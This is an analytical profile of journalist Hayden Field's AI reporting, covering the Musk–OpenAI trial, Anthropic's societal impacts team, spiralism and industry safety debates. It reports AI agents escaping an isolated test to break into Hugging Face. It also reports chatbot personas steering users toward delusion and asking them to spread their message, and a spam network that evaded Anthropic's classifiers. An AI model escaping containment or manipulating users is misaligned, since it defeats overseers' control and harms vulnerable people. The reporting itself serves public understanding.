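When Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial that spring, Field covered it with two colleagues. Her author page at The Verge, *Hayden Field*, lists a guide to the evidence, written with Adi Robertson, and *Elon Musk and Sam Altman's courtroom brawl could burn it all down*, written with Elizabeth Lopatto.

The evidence included emails from 2015, when the founders were still planning the company. Altman suggested a name connected with Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer. Musk liked the idea but wanted to avoid any association with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, because it "sounds too much like we are replacing humans". The exchange shows that the founders were already thinking about public fear of AI, but it has little bearing on whether anyone later broke a promise to Musk.

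Much of the testimony was about Altman's honesty, but on 18 May the nine jurors decided unanimously, after about two hours, that Musk had sued too late. They found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021 and so had missed a three-year deadline when he sued in 2024, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

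Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The jurors never considered the central question in his case, whether OpenAI's founders had misused his $38 million in donations to enrich themselves.

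## How has Field covered AI safety and judged what companies claim?

Shortly before Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon, Field examined its reputation as the most careful AI lab. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025) profiled the company's societal impacts team, which had nine members on a staff of more than 2,000. Nearly every large AI company has a safety team to prevent direct harms such as scams or help with bioweapons. The societal impacts team has the broader task of finding out how AI affects work, elections, opinions and emotional life. Field found no direct equivalent at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other big competitors.

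### "Inconvenient truths" at Anthropic

Deep Ganguli, who built the team, was research director at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI when OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. The pace of improvement worried him, and he wanted to help guide the technology. His friend Jack Clark, formerly OpenAI's policy director, recruited him to Anthropic, where he worked alone at first. He told Field that he looked for "inconvenient truths", facts about AI that technology companies have reasons not to publicise, and wanted both Anthropic's leaders and the public to hear them.

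Before Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, the team tested models and tried to predict how people would use them. After the launch, the team had no way to see what thousands, and later millions, of users were doing. So it built Clio, a tool that groups conversations by topic and shows which uses are common, much as Google Trends does for searches. The groups range from large ones, such as writing video scripts or developing apps, to small ones, such as dream interpretation and crossword hints. Ganguli described the design as a compromise, because the team would have learned most by giving users no privacy.

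The profile's best example of an inconvenient truth is a failure in Anthropic's own safety monitoring. Miles McCain and Alex Tamkin worked with the company's safeguards team, using Clio to look for misuse. They found people generating explicit sexual stories, and a network of bots trying to use the free version of Claude to write search engine spam. Anthropic's classifiers had missed the spam network. The researchers published their findings, and the company improved its detection of coordinated misuse. McCain told Field he was "pretty surprised" that they could be so open about the system's failings.

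In this case the research clearly changed something. But the finding was fairly easy to publish, because outsiders were abusing the product and Anthropic could stop them without losing paying customers. Publishing a result that cost the company money would be a harder test of the team's freedom, and the profile has no example of that.

Field asked whether executives who eventually need to make a profit would listen to the team. Ganguli said he had felt supported throughout his four years there. Most of the team nevertheless wanted its research to do more to improve Claude and products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Ganguli discussed how to do this in monthly meetings with Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, but did not talk regularly with Amodei. Amodei once messaged him to suggest studying AI's economic effects, not knowing that the team was already discussing how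 to do it. That work became Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude in different places.

Clio is also limited to what happens inside a conversation. It can show that many people ask Claude for career advice but not whether they follow it, and McCain said this left the team "to sort of guess" at the effect on society. Ganguli planned to add surveys and interviews as the team began studying people who use Claude for friendship or emotional support.

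The most urgent problem in that area was "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot draws a user into delusions. Field wrote that it had been "a main driver behind some teen suicides", a strong causal claim for which she named no source.

Anthropic's public relations staff stayed with Field throughout her visit and refused to show her the team's workspace, or even a photograph of it with the screens obscured. Saffron Huang, one of the researchers, apparently kept a tungsten cube on her desk, but Field had to take the team's word for it. She used this to make the wider point that the team's work needed Anthropic's approval.

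Field was open about these restrictions, but everyone she quoted by name worked at Anthropic. A former employee could have spoken more freely about whether managers ever blocked or softened a report. Huang and her colleague Kunal Handa had worried about this when choosing between Anthropic and graduate study at MIT. Ganguli reassured them that in his experience the company let the team publish awkward findings.

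### How long can the team stay independent?

Two days after the profile appeared, Field discussed it with Nilay Patel on *The tiny team trying to keep AI from destroying everything* (2025), an episode of The Verge's interview podcast Decoder. Patel's introduction, which The Verge published as *Anthropic’s quest to study the negative effects of AI is under pressure*, compared the team to content moderators at social media companies. He said that Meta had repeatedly spent money on problems its products caused, but that the resources then ran out and the products stayed much the same. He said this history was why Field was interested in the team.

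In the conversation, Anthropic's caution was treated as both sincere and good for business. Companies and governments provide most of the money in AI, and they prefer suppliers that seem responsible. A team like Ganguli's can also help a company argue that it polices itself and needs no federal regulation. That motive fits Anthropic less well than its competitors, because Amodei had been unusually open to regulation.

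Political pressure was a more immediate threat. President Trump had ordered the government not to buy what he called "woke AI", and his AI adviser, David Sacks, had attacked Anthropic for opposing a moratorium on state AI laws. Amodei responded with a statement about the goals he shared with the administration. An unwelcome report from the team could strain relations with the administration, although Decoder suggested that the team's focus on broad social trends might protect it, since the order was about how chatbots answer.

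Field gives her own view most clearly in the profile, where she wrote that the team's freedom "may not last forever" and that "plenty of tech companies love transparency until it's bad for business". She had good reason for doubt, because in 2024 OpenAI closed two groups working on long-term risk, but she did not report any plan to close this team.

### Spiralism

In August 2026 Field wrote about spiralism, a quasi-spiritual movement that grew out of conversations with chatbots. Adele Lopez, an AI researcher, had coined the name after finding the same ideas in thousands of these conversations. According to *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), which summarizes The Verge's article, users described contact with "the Spiral", a mystical force connected with consciousness, hidden physics and rights for AI. They also felt a duty to spread the word.

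According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), The Verge traced most cases to long, personal exchanges in which users began asking a chatbot about its identity or beliefs. The conversation then drifted towards mysticism and AI rights, and the chatbot might ask the user to pass on its message. Lopez estimated that there were about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, but the true number is uncertain.

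CivAI, a non-profit that investigated the same pattern, found that most of the cases it examined began with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Users then moved the personas their chatbots had adopted to other companies' models. About 30% of the personas CivAI tracked organised a project such as a manifesto or an online community. The Verge reported that posts about spiralism fell sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, though Lopez said about half of the accounts she had first recorded were still active and devoted to the subject.

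GPT-4o cannot be the whole explanation, because Lopez produced similar behaviour in a small Google model. Its training data ended in August 2024, before spiralism spread, so it cannot have learned the behaviour from believers' posts. But she did this deliberately, so her test does not show how often it would happen in ordinary use. Research at Anthropic supports The Verge's account of the trigger. Emotional confessions and philosophical questions about a model's identity moved the tested models away from their usual assistant persona, while coding and writing had much less effect.

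The psychiatrist Joe Pierre doubts that spiralism is a religion or a cult. Jacobs (2026) reports in *Spiralism* that Pierre considers it a modern form of the ELIZA effect, the tendency to see human qualities in a computer that communicates like a person. In his view, users feed a language model nonsense and get nonsense back, and together they move further and further from reality.

Lopez calls the phenomenon "parasitic AI" and describes personas that persuade people to serve the personas' interests. She and Pierre both describe a loop in which user and chatbot reinforce each other, but they disagree mainly about how much of this to attribute to the software. Pierre's account requires fewer assumptions but does not explain why unrelated users and different models arrived at the same spirals, and TechRepublic concluded that nobody yet knew.

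Lopez was also more measured about the harm than the word "parasitic" suggests. In her original post, *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, she wrote that psychosis was the exception and many cases were fairly benign, although most seemed parasitic to her. The effects she described ranged from preventing suicide to causing it.

### Safety pact or cartel?

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the whole AI industry to slow down. By that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described their new position as putting safety ahead of growth, even at a cost. In an analysis that month, Field considered whether the proposal was a safety pact or a cartel.

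A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit supply or competition among themselves. Slower development could give researchers more time to test each model and also save the companies some of the cost of racing one another. Field's April article on AI prices had shown how high that cost was.

Three months earlier, after Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated pause with outside verification, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it. The September proposal asked the government to make the slowdown binding on everyone. That could solve the legal problem, since the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a private deal, but it would not remove the suspicion that established companies wanted rules that would be harder for newcomers to meet.

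Critics had already raised that suspicion in July, when 1,134 people in the industry signed an open letter asking Washington for a way to slow AI down. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported two other objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that the signatories included chief executives who could "just stop".

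The labs answered Sinofsky that a company that stopped alone would fall behind. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), that was why executives and researchers wanted governments, competitors or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead at all costs "absurd" given the stakes. The labs' answer is reasonable, but it makes the plan depend on governments, and Parekh noted that neither Washington nor Beijing had taken it up. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had opposed a slowdown two days before Amodei's appeal. He had a commercial interest too, since Nvidia sells the chips the race requires.

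### The people who had warned about rogue AI

Also in September, Field published a feature on safety researchers who had long warned that AI systems might escape human control. She did part of the reporting on the day news broke that agents built on OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. That July, the agents had escaped from an isolated security test, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not know it was responsible until it checked, according to *Rogue AI aren’t science fiction anymore*, by Field's colleague Robert Hart in The Verge's newsletter The Stepback.

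For years critics had answered such warnings by saying that nothing like that had ever happened, and that talk of uncontrollable AI distracted people from existing harms such as bias, misinformation and sexual deepfakes. The attack largely refuted the first argument but not the second, because those harms continue whether or not agents escape. At Morning Brew, Field had interviewed Margaret Mitchell and others who worked on those problems, so her reporting has covered both groups' concerns.

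The attack's implications for AI itself are less clear. Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, told Scientific American that it showed the problem of misspecified goals, in which a system pursues its objective in ways its developers did not intend. Hart reported that other companies soon disclosed similar incidents, many with mundane causes. For example, some companies had lowered a model's safeguards for a test and relied on an outside contractor whose supposedly secure environment was not secure. Better engineering would prevent many of those escapes but would not correct an agent's goals.

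Interviews from the day of the news can show how researchers reacted, but they are weaker evidence about what went wrong. Better evidence came later, in a 91-page report by outside researchers. Platformer reported that OpenAI had given them access to information about the attack, and that two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days on it in July and August. OpenAI had no legal duty to give them access, so even the best account of the attack depended on the company's cooperation.

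Field's interest in these researchers does not tell readers how likely she thinks an AI catastrophe is.

### Cruelty toward Claude

In October 2026 Field had an exclusive on Anthropic's ban on sustained cruelty toward Claude. The Indian newspaper Business Standard reported that the rule would take effect on 12 November and apply only in extreme cases. Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research would still be allowed. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether its models had moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake, so the ban is a precaution rather than a claim that Claude suffers.

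Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and cannot suffer. If he is right, the ban protects nobody, but it has very little effect on users because it doesn't restrict ordinary use.

### What Field says about her own coverage

In November 2025 Meredith Klein, who writes about the media, asked Field what was driving her work at The Verge. *What's driving AI coverage for Fields of The Verge* (Roush, 2025) includes part of the interview. Field named AI's effects on society, the industry's power dynamics, regulation, and who was pushing the technology forward. She had not written about policy for some time before joining The Verge, but found it increasingly central because US states were "taking things into their own hands" and some of their bills were becoming household names.

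She also wanted to compare what companies promised with what they delivered. Her examples were AI browsers and agents, which sometimes could not do what their makers claimed. A reporter can check such claims by trying the product. Anthropic's assurances about its societal impacts team and OpenAI's about its Pentagon contract were much harder to check. Field could not, for example, watch Anthropic's managers decide what to publish.

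The Harry Walker Agency, which books Field as a speaker, advertises her as someone who finds out whether chief executives are right that AI will change everything. It says she can help business audiences tell lasting changes from "passing hype". This pitch makes her sound more uniformly sceptical than she was with Klein. She said AI systems in science and biomedicine were often "surpassing expectations", and she found that exciting.
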